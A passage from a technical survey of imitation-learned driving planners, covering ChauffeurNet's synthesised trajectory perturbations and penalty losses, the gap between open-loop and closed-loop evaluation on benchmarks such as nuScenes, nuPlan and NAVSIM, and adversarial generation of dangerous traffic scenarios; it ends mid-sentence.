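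Companies with large fleets can make a stronger argument, as Tesla has long done about its customers' cars. If a million cars each drive for an hour a day, 0.03% of their driving amounts to 300 hours of difficult situations every day. An event that happens once in 100 million miles has only about a 5% chance of appearing in the 5.6 million miles of Waymo's study, but at 30 miles an hour, one of the million cars would encounter it about every three days. Software in the cars can also select the interesting moments, so the company doesn't have to store the rest.

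This is a good argument for finding rare events, but a weaker one for training on more hours of all kinds of driving. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that in the study with 30,000 hours, adding rare scenarios worked better than adding randomly chosen ones. Xu and colleagues argue in their survey of training methods that large amounts of ordinary driving bring rapidly diminishing returns. They propose choosing scenarios by their risk, how uncertain the current model is about them, and how much they differ from the existing training data. By these criteria, the most useful scenarios change as the model improves.

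Recordings from a larger fleet still mostly show people avoiding danger. They also lack examples of the policy's mistakes, because human drivers don't make them. A larger fleet doesn't change the training objective either, so an average loss still treats braking too hard and braking too softly as equal errors.

The content of the data can matter more than the amount. In Seyam and colleagues' experiment, 50 hazard scenes totalling about four and a half minutes roughly halved each planner's collision rate.

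## ChauffeurNet: synthesised mistakes and penalties for bad outcomes

Extra hours of careful driving add few mistakes for a policy to learn from. In 2018 three researchers at Waymo, Mayank Bansal, Alex Krizhevsky and Abhijit Ogale, created mistakes by bending the paths in recordings they already had. They also changed the training objective to penalise a plan that ran into another car more heavily than one that strayed just as far into empty road.

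The team first tried plain imitation. *ChauffeurNet* reports that the resulting policy could get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it, when there was room to pass. The policy had learned from about 60 days of driving. The paper gives the number of examples as both 30 million and about 26 million. The smaller number is probably right, since 60 days at five examples a second come to 25.9 million. The team had removed long stretches in which the car stood still, and all motorway driving, which would have required the network to look further ahead.

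### From a drawing to a path

ChauffeurNet is a mid-to-mid system, so its network never receives a camera image. A separate perception system locates other road users with cameras and laser scanners, and software draws them from above, together with a map recorded in advance. Each drawing has 400 by 400 pixels and covers a square of 80 by 80 metres, so a pixel is 20 cm wide. The ego vehicle is always at the same spot, with 64 metres of the drawing ahead of it, 16 behind and 40 on either side. The network receives several such drawings:

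- the road map in colour, with lanes, kerbs, crossings and stop signs
- the traffic lights over the past second, shown by the brightness of the lanes they control (brightest for red, darkest for green or for a light whose state is unknown)
- the speed limit, also shown by the brightness of the lanes
- the route the car should take
- the car's own outline
- all other road users over the past second, as rectangles
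- the car's own positions over the past eight seconds, as a trail of dots

During training, software rotates each scene by a random angle of up to 25 degrees. Otherwise the car would always point straight up in the image, and the network might learn to favour that direction.

A convolutional network called FeatureNet processes the drawings once and extracts features of the scene. A second network, AgentRNN, uses these features to build the path one point at a time. It is recurrent, which means that it applies the same weights at every step and receives its own earlier output as an input:

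1. AgentRNN receives the features, the number of the step, a memory image and its previous prediction of the car's outline.
2. It gives every pixel a probability of being the car's position 0.2 seconds later, and software picks the most probable pixel.
3. It also predicts the area that the whole car will cover, the car's heading and speed, and a correction for where within the 20 cm pixel the car will be.
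4. Software adds 1 to the memory image at the chosen pixel, and the next step begins.

After ten steps, the path covers two seconds. Most recurrent networks learn what to store in memory during training, but ChauffeurNet's memory is defined in advance as a picture of the points chosen so far. This simple memory made it possible to run all ten steps during training and add up the losses.

A separate controller turns the path into steering and braking. The team preferred this division because different vehicles may need different commands to follow the same path. NVIDIA later found much the same when it replaced PilotNet's steering command with a trajectory. One plan took 160 milliseconds to compute, nearly all of it in AgentRNN. At 15 metres per second, the car covers 2.4 metres in that time.

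### Why a drawing is easy to alter

Software can move the recorded car half a metre to the right just by shifting everything else on the drawing 2.5 pixels to the left, and can turn the car by rotating the drawing. Lanes and rectangles keep their correct shapes because the map and the perception system have already supplied their positions on the ground.

A camera image doesn't contain those positions, which is why the lamp posts leaned in NVIDIA's shifted images. Software also has to fill in whatever was hidden from the original position. Large rotations are even harder. ChauffeurNet's training included rotations of up to 60 degrees, and if a camera with a 60-degree field of view turns that far, the new view doesn't overlap the recorded one. Neural reconstruction has since made such views possible for cameras too, and *SimScale* (2025) uses them to train planners.

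The altered drawing still contains only what the perception system detected from the original position. From half a metre further left, the sensors might have picked up a pedestrian behind a parked van, but she won't appear in the drawing.

### Hiding the car's past

The network can use the trail of past positions as a shortcut. A driver approaching a stop sign has usually begun to brake, so the dots of the trail get closer together. The network can predict the recorded path by continuing this deceleration, without using the stop sign. But when the network drives, the trail records its own motion. Because it has not begun to brake, the dots are evenly spaced, and it never stops.

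The team therefore removed the trail from half of the training examples, leaving only the current position. In these examples, the stop sign is the best available clue that the car should stop.

Removing the trail also removes the only direct evidence of the car's speed. In one example without the trail, the network's first prediction spread out along the lane because the car could have been travelling at many different speeds. Software then picked one position from that spread, which implied a speed, and by the fifth step the prediction was much more compact.

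Every model in the Waymo experiments used this dropout, so they don't show how much it helped. Later results are mixed. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) tested the technique on camera images in CARLA's dense traffic. Policies with access to past images completed 34.0% of trips with dropout and 33.0% without it, while a policy that received only the current image and speed completed 42.7%. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023) similarly found that planners drove better in closed loop when they received only the car's current position, but also that a form of dropout in the part of the network that processes the car's own state largely solved the problem.

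### Bending the recorded path

To create an example of a mistake, the team kept the start and end of a recorded path and altered its midpoint, which represents the present moment. Software moved the car at that point by a random distance of up to 0.5 metres in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees (π/3 radians). It then fitted a smooth curve through the three points. The first half of the curve shows how the car left the recorded path, and the second half, which leads back to that path, is the new label.

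The team discarded curves too tight for a real car but kept those that hit another road user or left the road. A shift of half a metre on its own would rarely cause either outcome. In a lane 3.6 metres wide, a car 1.8 metres wide would still be 40 cm from the line. On a narrow street with parked cars, though, half a metre may be enough to cause a collision. The change of heading probably causes more of these failures, because a car pointing 40 degrees away from its lane has to swing wide before it can return.

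Each altered example counted only a tenth as much as a real one in training, so that the network would not learn to swerve for no reason.

If the curve back to the lane in one of these examples passes through a parked van, the imitation loss rewards the network for planning to drive through the van.

### Penalties for collisions and for leaving the road

The team added losses that measure the outcome of a plan directly. At each step of the path, the collision loss is

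$$\mathcal{L}_{collision}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}B_i\,O_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels in the drawing, $B_i$ is the predicted probability that the ego vehicle will cover pixel $i$, and $O_i$ is 1 if the recording shows another road user there at that moment and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the drawing has only three rows and four columns, and a parked van fills the top two rows of the two right-hand columns:

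$$B=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.8&0.3&0\\0&0.9&0.4&0\\0&0.9&0.1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad O=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying the two grids cell by cell leaves only 0.3 and 0.4, where the predicted car overlaps the van. Their sum, 0.7, divided by the 12 cells gives a loss of about 0.058. Training can reduce the loss only by lowering those two probabilities, which moves the predicted car to the left. The 0.1 in the bottom row adds nothing to the loss because that part of the road is empty.

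On unaltered recordings, this loss would matter only early in training, when the network still makes large errors. The human driver passed the van without touching it, so a network that imitates the driver well might predict 0.01 in each of the two cells, giving a loss of only 0.02/12, or about 0.0017. In an altered example, however, the path to be copied may itself run through the van. The better the network copies that path, the larger the collision loss becomes, so the loss remains useful throughout training.

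The penalty also distinguishes between plans that have the same squared error. In the earlier example of the child in the road, the plan that brakes harder than the driver did has no collision loss. The plan that brakes too gently reaches the child after about 1.7 seconds, so its last two points overlap with her if she is still there.

Two other penalties have the same form:

$$\mathcal{L}_{onroad}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}B_i\,(1-R_i)$$

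$$\mathcal{L}_{geom}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}B_i\,(1-G_i)$$

$R_i$ is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere, so the on-road loss grows as more of the predicted car covers the pavement or a central reservation. $G_i$ is 1 inside a car-width band along the path the model should copy, so the geometry loss penalises a plan that leaves this band sideways, but not one that follows it too slowly or too fast.

All three penalties apply to the predicted area of the car, but the controller follows the separately predicted points. The penalties therefore affect the points only indirectly, through the layers that both outputs share and through the predicted area that AgentRNN receives at its next step. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), at the Chinese technology company Baidu, later made this effect direct in *Exploring Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving with Feedback Synthesizer and Differentiable Rasterization*.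 They drew the car's shape at each predicted point with a differentiable formula, so the penalty for a collision adjusts the points themselves during training.

The Waymo network also learned two auxiliary tasks, predicting where other road users would go and marking which pixels are road. The planned path does not use these predictions. The team included the tasks because they rely on the same features as planning, so learning them should improve those features.

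### Switching imitation off at random

When an altered path hits a van, the imitation losses pull the plan towards the van and the collision loss pushes it away. The total loss has a weight for each group:

$$\mathcal{L}=w_{imit}\sum\mathcal{L}_{imit}+w_{env}\sum\mathcal{L}_{env}$$

The first group compares the plan with the recorded or altered path. The second contains the three penalties and the two auxiliary tasks.

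With equal weights, the imitation losses are likely to dominate. A car 4.5 metres long covers about 200 of the drawing's 160,000 pixels, so even a plan that puts the car exactly on top of another one has a collision loss of only about 0.001 per step, unless the team rescaled it. The imitation loss for position is about 0.7 when the network gives the correct pixel a probability of one half.

An obvious remedy is to set $w_{imit}$ to 0.5 for every example. The team also tried imitation dropout, which sets $w_{imit}$ to 0 or 1 at random with equal probability, so the network learns from half of the examples without any imitation loss. It could not learn from the penalties alone, because a network that predicts a probability of 0 everywhere, and so places the car nowhere, incurs none of them.

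The two remedies have the same total loss on average, since the average of 0 and 1 is also 0.5. They therefore have the same optimum, so if they produce different drivers, the cause must be the course of training or chance.

### Five models in simulation

The team trained five models, each with a different combination of these methods, and tested them in closed loop. All five could stop at stop signs and red lights and follow straight and curved lanes, so the comparison depends on three harder tests with 20 scenarios each. *ChauffeurNet* gives the results as percentages, which are converted below to numbers of scenarios.

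| Model | Training | Parked car: passed / hit / stuck | Recovery: recovered / stuck | Slow car: slowed / hit / stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | Imitation with past-motion dropout | 4 / 10 / 6 | 0 / 20 | 15 / 0 / 5 |
| M1 | M0 plus altered paths | 11 / 9 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| M2 | M1 plus penalties and auxiliary tasks | 8 / 12 / 0 | 10 / 10 | 19 / 1 / 0 |
| M3 | M2 with imitation at half weight | 11 / 9 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
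| M4 | M2 with imitation dropout | 18 / 2 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 17 / 1 / 2 |

In the recovery test, the car approached a bend off the lane centre and with the wrong heading. M0 failed in all 20 scenarios, despite its 60 days of training data. Training on altered paths was enough for M1 to recover in the ten scenarios with lower starting speeds. M3 and M4 also recovered at higher speeds, which the team attributed to the greater influence of the penalties.

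The parked-car test combined four locations with five starting speeds. Altered paths stopped the car from getting stuck, but M1 still hit the parked car nearly as often as M0. Adding the penalties slightly increased collisions at first, and halving the weight of imitation only brought them back to nine. Collisions became rare only with imitation dropout.

M4 still hit the parked car in 10% of scenarios. The team cautioned that this does not measure its absolute performance. In some scenarios M4 started too fast and too close to the parked car to steer round it in time, and the team had no perfect driver for comparison to show how many collisions were avoidable.

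M3 drove better than M4 behind a slow car. It slowed down correctly in all 20 scenarios, while M4 had one collision and grazed the left edge of the road twice when trying to overtake. Those two scenarios had the largest differences in speed. Imitation dropout seems to have made M4 more willing to go round obstacles, which helps with a parked car but not always with a moving one.

These tests provide strong evidence that the altered paths help and weaker evidence for the rest. The evidence that the penalties help the car avoid parked cars comes entirely from M4. The paper also reports only one result per model, and Codevilla and colleagues later found that chance in training can change such results a great deal. The team didn't test penalties without altered paths, so its explanation of why the two belong together is plausible but has no direct experimental support.

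### Checking the cues and the recordings

To test whether M4 responded to the right causes, the team ran 20 scenarios with and without the stop signs drawn, and another 20 with and without the other vehicles. M4 behaved correctly every time, for example by stopping when the sign was there and driving on when it was missing. This kind of intervention isn't possible with recordings alone, but in a drawn scene it only requires deleting a shape.

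In another simulated drive, M4 stopped for a light that was turning red instead of following the vehicles ahead through the junction. These checks rule out two or three shortcuts, but a network can rely on many others that nobody has thought to test. *Learning to Drive*, Waymo's post about the research, argues that a network can't build a causal model of driving just by observing correlations, and needs to test alternatives in simulation.

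The team also compared M0 and M4 in open loop, on 10,000 examples of human driving. M0's predicted points were closer to the human path, although M4 drove far better. This is expected, since M0 trained only to match the recordings, while M4 trained without imitation losses half of the time. When the test examples contained altered paths, M0 made larger errors than M1 because it often failed to plan a way back.

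### On the test track

Waymo then installed M4 in a Chrysler Pacifica minivan in place of its usual planner and let it drive on a private test track. Videos on the *ChauffeurNet* website show the minivan following a curved lane, stopping at stop signs and turning. The website's videos of parked cars, traffic lights and queues come from simulation. The team reported smooth driving over long periods but didn't publish the distance driven or the number of interventions, so the tests can't be compared with NVIDIA's figures for PilotNet.

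The paper lists several failures:

- The drawing reaches only 40 metres to each side, which makes it difficult to join a road at a T-junction. A car approaching from the side at 50 km/h crosses those 40 metres in less than three seconds.
- The network could not handle U-turns or cul-de-sacs, for which it would have needed more examples.
- It sometimes got stuck while edging past an obstacle at low speed.
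- It sometimes planned turns that the car could not make.
- In rare or unfamiliar situations it could be too aggressive, for example when overtaking a slow vehicle.

Larger drawings and more recordings might solve the first two. For rare or highly interactive situations, the team thought the car would need to practise in simulation.

### What other teams found

*Urban Driver* (Scheel, Bergamini and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test of the altered paths. The researchers, at Woven Planet's self-driving division, Level 5, rebuilt this part of ChauffeurNet with a different network and without the penalties. They trained it on 100 hours of driving in Palo Alto and tested it on 3,600 simulated drives of 25 seconds each, counting collisions and deviations of more than 2 metres from the recorded path.

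Plain behaviour cloning had 3,091 such failures per 1,000 miles, compared with 567 with altered paths. Deviations from the path fell from 1,618 to 82, and collisions at the front of the car fell from 79 to 16. Most of the remaining failures were other cars hitting the ego vehicle from behind, partly because the recorded traffic in the simulator cannot brake. When the network also received the car's past positions, with dropout, it had 843 failures, so leaving out the past worked better.

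In a separate experiment, Scheel and colleagues added a collision penalty to training that already used altered paths. Collisions fell from 772 to 264 per 1,000 miles. A penalty ten times as strong reduced them only to 568, so the penalty's weight needs careful tuning. These results are clearer evidence that a collision penalty helps than Waymo's own tests, where M2 hit the parked car more often than M1.

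Zhou and colleagues combined altered paths, penalties and imitation dropout in a planner trained on 400 hours of driving. The planner passed 38 of 70 simulated scenarios with these methods, up from 11 with imitation alone. They introduced the altered paths and the penalties together, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Both groups found that the car drove less comfortably. In Scheel and colleagues' tests, accelerations above 3 metres per second squared became about twice as frequent with altered paths. Zhou and colleagues scored comfort by how closely the car's turning and jerkiness resembled human driving, and the score fell by more than three quarters. A network that has learned to correct large deviations quickly may also correct small ones too sharply.

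The method also requires choosing how far to move the car, which Scheel and colleagues consider its main difficulty. In *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, which concerns choosing among a planner's proposed trajectories, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a 7 cm shift that disappeared when a simulated controller smoothed the path, and one of more than 2 metres that produced a mistake too obvious to teach much. They therefore calculate each shift so that the altered path narrowly avoids a violation or commits one of a chosen size. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* reports that altered paths are vital for combating compounding errors, but help only if the network's inputs are suitably normalised.

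### New mistakes but no new events

The phrase "synthesizing the worst" in the paper's subtitle is accurate only for the ego vehicle's own driving. The altered examples change that vehicle's path and leave everyone else where they were in the recording. In the scene with the cyclist and the parked van, software can put the car half a metre closer to the cyclist and bend its path until it touches her, but the software does not make her fall or open the van's door in front of her. The altered examples include a child running into the road only if the recording does.

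Other road users don't react to the altered path either. A real cyclist might brake or shout if a car drifted towards her, but the recorded one rides on. This matters little over two seconds and half a metre, but it would matter a great deal in a merge, where each driver's next move depends on the other's.

The method therefore fills one of the two gaps in recordings of good driving, the lack of examples of recovery. Its near-collisions also teach the car to keep away from obstacles already in the scene, and its penalties correct a training objective that would otherwise treat a collision like any other deviation. The other gap is sudden external hazards, and examples of these have to come from another source. Li and colleagues contrast ChauffeurNet with KING, which changes the paths of other road users to cause collisions.

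Bansal and colleagues were aware of this limit. They wrote that the most important next step was to explore rare and difficult scenarios thoroughly in simulation, perhaps with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. They had avoided it because it requires accurate models of how other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians behave. They suggested that ChauffeurNet could help by controlling the other vehicles in the simulation.

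Waymo did not plan to put the network in charge of its cars. Its researchers conceded in the paper that the network was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Baidu's learned planner also did worse than a traditional one. Even after Zhou and colleagues added examples from its own driving, it passed 49 of the 70 scenarios, while the traditional planner passed 62. Waymo's planner at the time combined machine learning with explicit reasoning, and the company had refined it over 10 million miles on public roads and billions in simulation. Waymo wrote that the bar for a fully learned system to replace it was "incredibly high".

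## Matching recordings is not the same as driving well

*ChauffeurNet*'s plain imitator stayed closer to recorded human paths than Waymo's best version did, but it drove far worse. Researchers usually measure such closeness in open loop, by the average displacement error (ADE), also called the L2 error. The policy plans a path from a recorded moment, and software compares each planned position with where the human-driven car was at that time:

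$$\text{ADE}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert\hat{p}_k-p_k\rVert$$

Here $\hat{p}_k$ is the planned position, $p_k$ is the recorded one and $K$ is the number of positions. On nuScenes, $K$ is usually six, with one position every half second for three seconds.

Suppose a human driver on an empty road starts a lane change immediately, moving left at 0.9 metres per second. The policy plans the same lane change but starts it two seconds later, which harms nobody. Measured every half second for three seconds, the two paths are 0.45, 0.9, 1.35, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.8 metres apart, so the average error is 1.35 metres.

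In another scene, the driver passes a kerb with 30 cm to spare, and the policy's path drifts towards it by 0, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 cm at successive half-second steps. The car hits the kerb after two and a half seconds, but the average error is 17.5 cm, about an eighth of the error for the harmless lane change.

### Steering error and driving success in CARLA

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018), Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 steering networks in the CARLA simulator to find out how well open-loop error predicts driving. The networks differed in depth, loss function and amount of training data, from 12 minutes to 80 hours. Each network attempted 25 trips at several stages of its training, while a program with full knowledge of the town controlled the throttle and brake.

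The researchers took the results from an unfamiliar town and weather and looked at the half with the lowest steering error. In that half, the correlation between squared steering error and the share of trips completed had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. Differences in error therefore accounted for about 15% of the variation in completion rates.

The correlation rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included disturbed steering, and to 0.77 when they included views from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. Policies need off-centre views in training for the same reason. Changing the measure also raised the correlation, to 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for checking only whether the network chose left, straight or right. Giving more weight to errors at high speed brought no further improvement.

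An average error can hide a single serious mistake. Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of its trips. The one that crashed had made a large mistake in a turn, which hardly affected its average. In 12 comparisons between training settings, the network with the lowest squared error drove best only six times.

### Good scores without cameras

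Many later papers compared planners on nuScenes, which consists of 1,000 short scenes from Boston and Singapore. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, tested a small network that received no images. Its input was 21 numbers encoding the car's position and heading at four recent moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its average error was 0.29 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD, a much larger system that uses cameras.

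The command contained part of the answer, because software derived it from the human driver's path over the next three seconds. Zhai and colleagues described their own network as an impractical toy.

Papers on nuScenes also report a collision rate, which measures how often the planned positions overlap with other road users. VAD did slightly better on this measure, at 0.14% compared with 0.19%, but the difference was only two or three of 4,819 test samples. The check was also coarse. It divided the ground into 50 cm squares, and about 2% of the human drivers' paths counted as collisions.

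Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, traced the result to the dataset, in which 73.9% of the driving is straight ahead. When they also removed the past positions from the network's input, its error was still only 0.35 metres. When they gave VAD blank images, it could no longer detect anything, but its error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Halving the speed reading raised the error to 3.19 metres. VAD therefore relied heavily on the car's own motion, the same cue that kept cars in CARLA from moving off, and it could score well on the test by doing so.

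Li and colleagues then counted how often planned paths crossed the edge of the road. The network without cameras did so in 2.9% of cases and UniAD in 1.7%. An optional program that pushes UniAD's plans away from other road users reduced collisions from 0.62% to 0.51% but raised the rate of edge crossings to 7.8%. However, a plan can also score well on this measure by barely moving. When the researchers set VAD's speed reading to zero, it planned to stay almost still and crossed the edge less often.

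### A simple rule beats learned planners on nuPlan

nuPlan combines 1,300 hours of recorded driving with a simulator, so researchers can test the same planner in open and closed loop. Planners receive a detailed map and the exact positions of other road users instead of images. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared learned planners there with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule for following traffic published in 2000. IDM keeps to the middle of a lane and calculates only the acceleration:

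$$\text{acceleration}=a\,\big[\,1-(v/v_0)^{\delta}-(s^*/s)^2\,\big]$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $s$ the gap to the vehicle ahead and $s^*$ the gap it should keep. Engineers choose the maximum acceleration $a$ and the exponent $\delta$ by hand. For example, suppose $a=1$ metre per second squared, $v_0=15$ metres per second, $\delta=4$ and $s^*=20$ metres. A car travelling at 10 metres per second, 40 metres behind another, accelerates at 0.55 metres per second squared. If the gap shrinks to 10 metres, it brakes at 3.2 metres per second squared.

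The table gives scores out of 100 on 1,118 scenarios. The open-loop score measures closeness to the human path over eight seconds. The closed-loop scores cover collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort over 15 seconds of driving.

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| GC-PGP (learned) | 83 | 59 | 55 |
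| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| IDM (rule) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid (rules plus network) | 84 | 93 | 92 |

IDM had the worst open-loop score but drove better than every purely learned planner. In one scenario it chose a different lane from the human driver, which gave it a very poor open-loop score but caused no driving problems. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, then drifted off the road as its errors accumulated. It had the best open-loop score, although it received no information about other road users.

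Dauner and colleagues' PDM-Closed simulates 15 variants of IDM with different speeds and positions in the lane, and picks the best. Its scoring closely resembles nuPlan's, so some of its lead may come from fitting the test.

PDM-Hybrid shows most clearly that a planner can match recordings better without driving better. It is PDM-Closed plus a small network that adjusts only the planned positions more than two seconds ahead. nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so the car drove as before, but its open-loop score doubled from 42 to 84.

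The open-loop score clearly didn't show which planners drove better. But a simple rule wouldn't necessarily do best on a real street, since the planners had perfect perception and even PDM-Closed can't change lanes.

### What newer tests let the policy change

Newer tests score a plan by its consequences instead of how closely it matches a recording. They differ in how much of the test the policy's choices can affect.

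| Test | What the policy's choices change | Other vehicles | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, open loop | Nothing | Replay the recording | Real |
| NAVSIM | The car's path for four seconds, from one plan | Replay the recording | Real |
| NAVSIM v2 | The same, plus which follow-up views count most | React by the IDM rule | Real, then rendered |
| Bench2Drive | The car's path and view throughout a route | Simulated | Computer graphics |
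| HUGSIM | The car's path and view at every step | React to the car | Rendered from a reconstruction |
| AlpaSim, 2026 challenge | The car's path and view, ten times a second | Replay the recording | Rendered from a reconstruction |
| Odyssey, non-reactive version | The car's path and view | Replay the recording | Rendered from a reconstruction |

*NAVSIM* (2024) describes a compromise between open and closed loop. The policy receives real sensor data once and plans four seconds of driving, and a simple model of the car follows the plan. The score is

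$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the road. EP measures progress, C measures comfort, and TTC is 0 if the car comes too close to a collision. In the two invented examples, the plan that hits the kerb would now score 0, and the late lane change would lose little or nothing.

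Scores also depend on which scenes are tested. On unselected recordings, a car that held its speed and direction scored 79 out of 100, and the human driver scored 91. After the NAVSIM team removed scenes that such a car could handle and scenes with bad labels, the car's score fell to 22 and the human driver's rose to 95. On the selected scenes, a network without cameras scored 66, while four systems with cameras scored about 84.

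The best planners have since nearly reached the human score on NAVSIM. *Lao Siji* lists DrivoR at 93.7, but also reports that DrivoR and the two other planners it lists above 89 each failed at least half of the closed-loop scenes in AlpaSim. *NAVSIM* had warned of such a gap, because in its benchmark the policy never has to deal with the results of its own plan.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage to address this, which became NAVSIM v2. Before any planner takes the test, software renders views around the place where the human driver was after four seconds, up to 2 metres to either side. The planner makes a new plan from each view. A view at a distance of $d$ metres from the end of the planner's first path receives the weight

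$$w=e^{-d^2/0.2}$$

If the first path ends 0.1 metres from one view and 0.4 metres from another, with no other views nearby, the two views count for about 68% and 32% of the second-stage score. The final score is the product of the two stage scores, so to score well a planner has to cope with the kind of position its own plan leads to.

Across 83 planners, this score accounted for about 80% of the variation in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. It also needed 13 plans per scenario instead of 80. But the planners all worked from exact positions instead of images, and Cao and colleagues don't claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

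Bench2Drive is a full closed-loop test in CARLA. According to *EgoFSD* (2024), it has 220 test routes, and its recordings cover 44 kinds of interactive scenario. *DriveDPO* (2025) describes Bench2Drive's two main scores. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without a traffic violation. The driving score gives partial credit for the distance covered and deducts points for violations, so a car can earn points on a route it fails.

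*HUGSIM* (2024) introduced a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructed streets. Its HD-Score, as described in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), is the share of the route completed, weighted by safety and comfort at each step, so a car can't score well by standing still. The openpilot model, which often stalled, had the lowest HD-Score of seven systems, 0.182.

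The AlpaSim challenge uses a simpler rule. A run scores 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from its route. Otherwise, a car that covers at least 80% of the human driver's distance gets full marks, and one that covers 60% gets 0.75. Of the same seven systems, openpilot came third and WA-JEPA, which had narrowly led on HUGSIM, came fifth. Good closed-loop results therefore also depend on the choice of test. The two systems that beat openpilot had trained in AlpaSim.

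### Traffic that doesn't react and images that aren't real

In replayed traffic, the vehicle behind may hit a car that brakes earlier than the human driver did. NAVSIM doesn't count such collisions against the policy, which is fair, but this means traffic behind the car hardly affects the score.

Simulated traffic that reacts to the planner can be too accommodating. Dauner and colleagues found nuPlan's IDM vehicles unrealistically passive, and Sun and colleagues warn that a planner can speed up when it should yield and still avoid a simulated collision. Whether traffic reacts may matter less for ranking planners. *NAVSIM* reports that its scores agreed with nuPlan's closed-loop scores about equally well whether or not the traffic reacted.

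Cao and colleagues tested a planner trained only on real images to see how rendered ones affected it. On rendered copies of the same views, its mapping accuracy fell from 46.0 to 37.6, but its planning score fell only from 62.3 to 61.0. On rendered views from displaced positions, the planning score dropped to 44.2, while mapping accuracy barely changed. The unfamiliar positions therefore seem to have harmed planning much more than the rendering did.

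The small loss in planning is weaker evidence than it appears that the reconstructed images are realistic, because VAD planned almost as well with blank images. Cao and colleagues also excluded recordings with water drops on the cameras or lens flare, and reconstructions that looked poor. The test therefore provides little evidence about rain or low sun, where a camera-based car may need the most testing.

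### Displacement error in rare situations

Sun and colleagues compared three planners on Waymo's long-tail scenes and found that Poutine's plans added threats most often. Yet Poutine also had the lowest average displacement error over five seconds, 2.44 metres. RAP, whose plans added threats less often, had the highest, 2.62 metres.

Scoring planners against a few human-rated reference paths did not solve the problem. In one scene, the driver gave way to a cyclist, but a planner received the maximum score of 10 for following the top-rated reference path, which did not give way.

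The judgements about threats also have limits. Three researchers from the project agreed on 79% of scenes, but two other annotators were less consistent. Poutine added a threat in 73% of the scenes where RAP did, which Sun and colleagues cite as evidence that their measure is better at finding scenes that are hard for every planner. However, chance alone would produce much of that overlap, because Poutine added threats in more than half of all scenes.

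Within a single planner, larger displacement errors still tended to come with more threats, especially over five seconds rather than three. *DriveE2E* (2025) also argues that open-loop tests can be informative if their scenes are complex enough. On the *DriveE2E* scenes, the camera-free network that did so well on nuScenes had the largest displacement error, and in closed loop it successfully completed only 1% of its routes.

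## Generating dangerous traffic situations

Tests and training data do little for safety unless they include dangerous scenes. ChauffeurNet's altered paths add no hazards caused by other road users, so engineers have to create these by changing what those road users do. Many methods use adversarial search, in which a program looks for a change to a recorded scene that makes the planner fail.

### Searching for a collision

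Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, built an early system of this kind. Most earlier searches gave the planner the exact positions of all road users, so they could never expose a failure caused by a bus hiding a pedestrian. AdvSim alters the recorded laser scans too, and tests the whole driving system:

1. The program picks a vehicle in the recorded scene.
2. It proposes a small change to the vehicle's starting state, and a series of accelerations and changes in curvature within fixed limits.
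3. A bicycle model, a simple formula for how a steered vehicle moves, turns these into a path. The vehicle therefore can't slide sideways or turn on the spot.
4. The program replaces this path with the closest one from a set of feasible paths. None of them hits another road user or crosses the ego vehicle's recorded path at the wrong moment.
5. Software erases the vehicle from the laser scans and inserts it at its new positions, removing whatever it would now hide.
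6. The driving system plans from the altered scans. The program gives the plan a higher score for collisions, broken traffic rules, discomfort and distance from the human driver's path.
7. A search algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next change. After a set number of attempts, the program keeps the change with the highest score.

The search produced more than 4,000 scenarios for several driving systems. In one, a change to a bus's path led the ego vehicle to hit a pedestrian who was crossing the road.

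Step 4 ensures that the ego vehicle could have avoided every collision by driving as the human did, but it also excludes many emergencies. For example, if the human drove straight at a steady speed, the altered scene cannot include a van that pulls out so sharply that the human would have had to brake.

### Training against fresh attacks

A policy that trains on a fixed set of attacks may learn to handle only those. *CAT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore generates new attacks throughout training, based on how the policy currently drives. This requires a fast search, and CAT takes about three seconds per scene, compared with about two and a half minutes for an earlier method, STRIVE.

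CAT starts with a model of ordinary traffic, which proposes 32 paths for one nearby vehicle over the next eight seconds. The program compares each path with the policy's last five drives through the same scene and calculates

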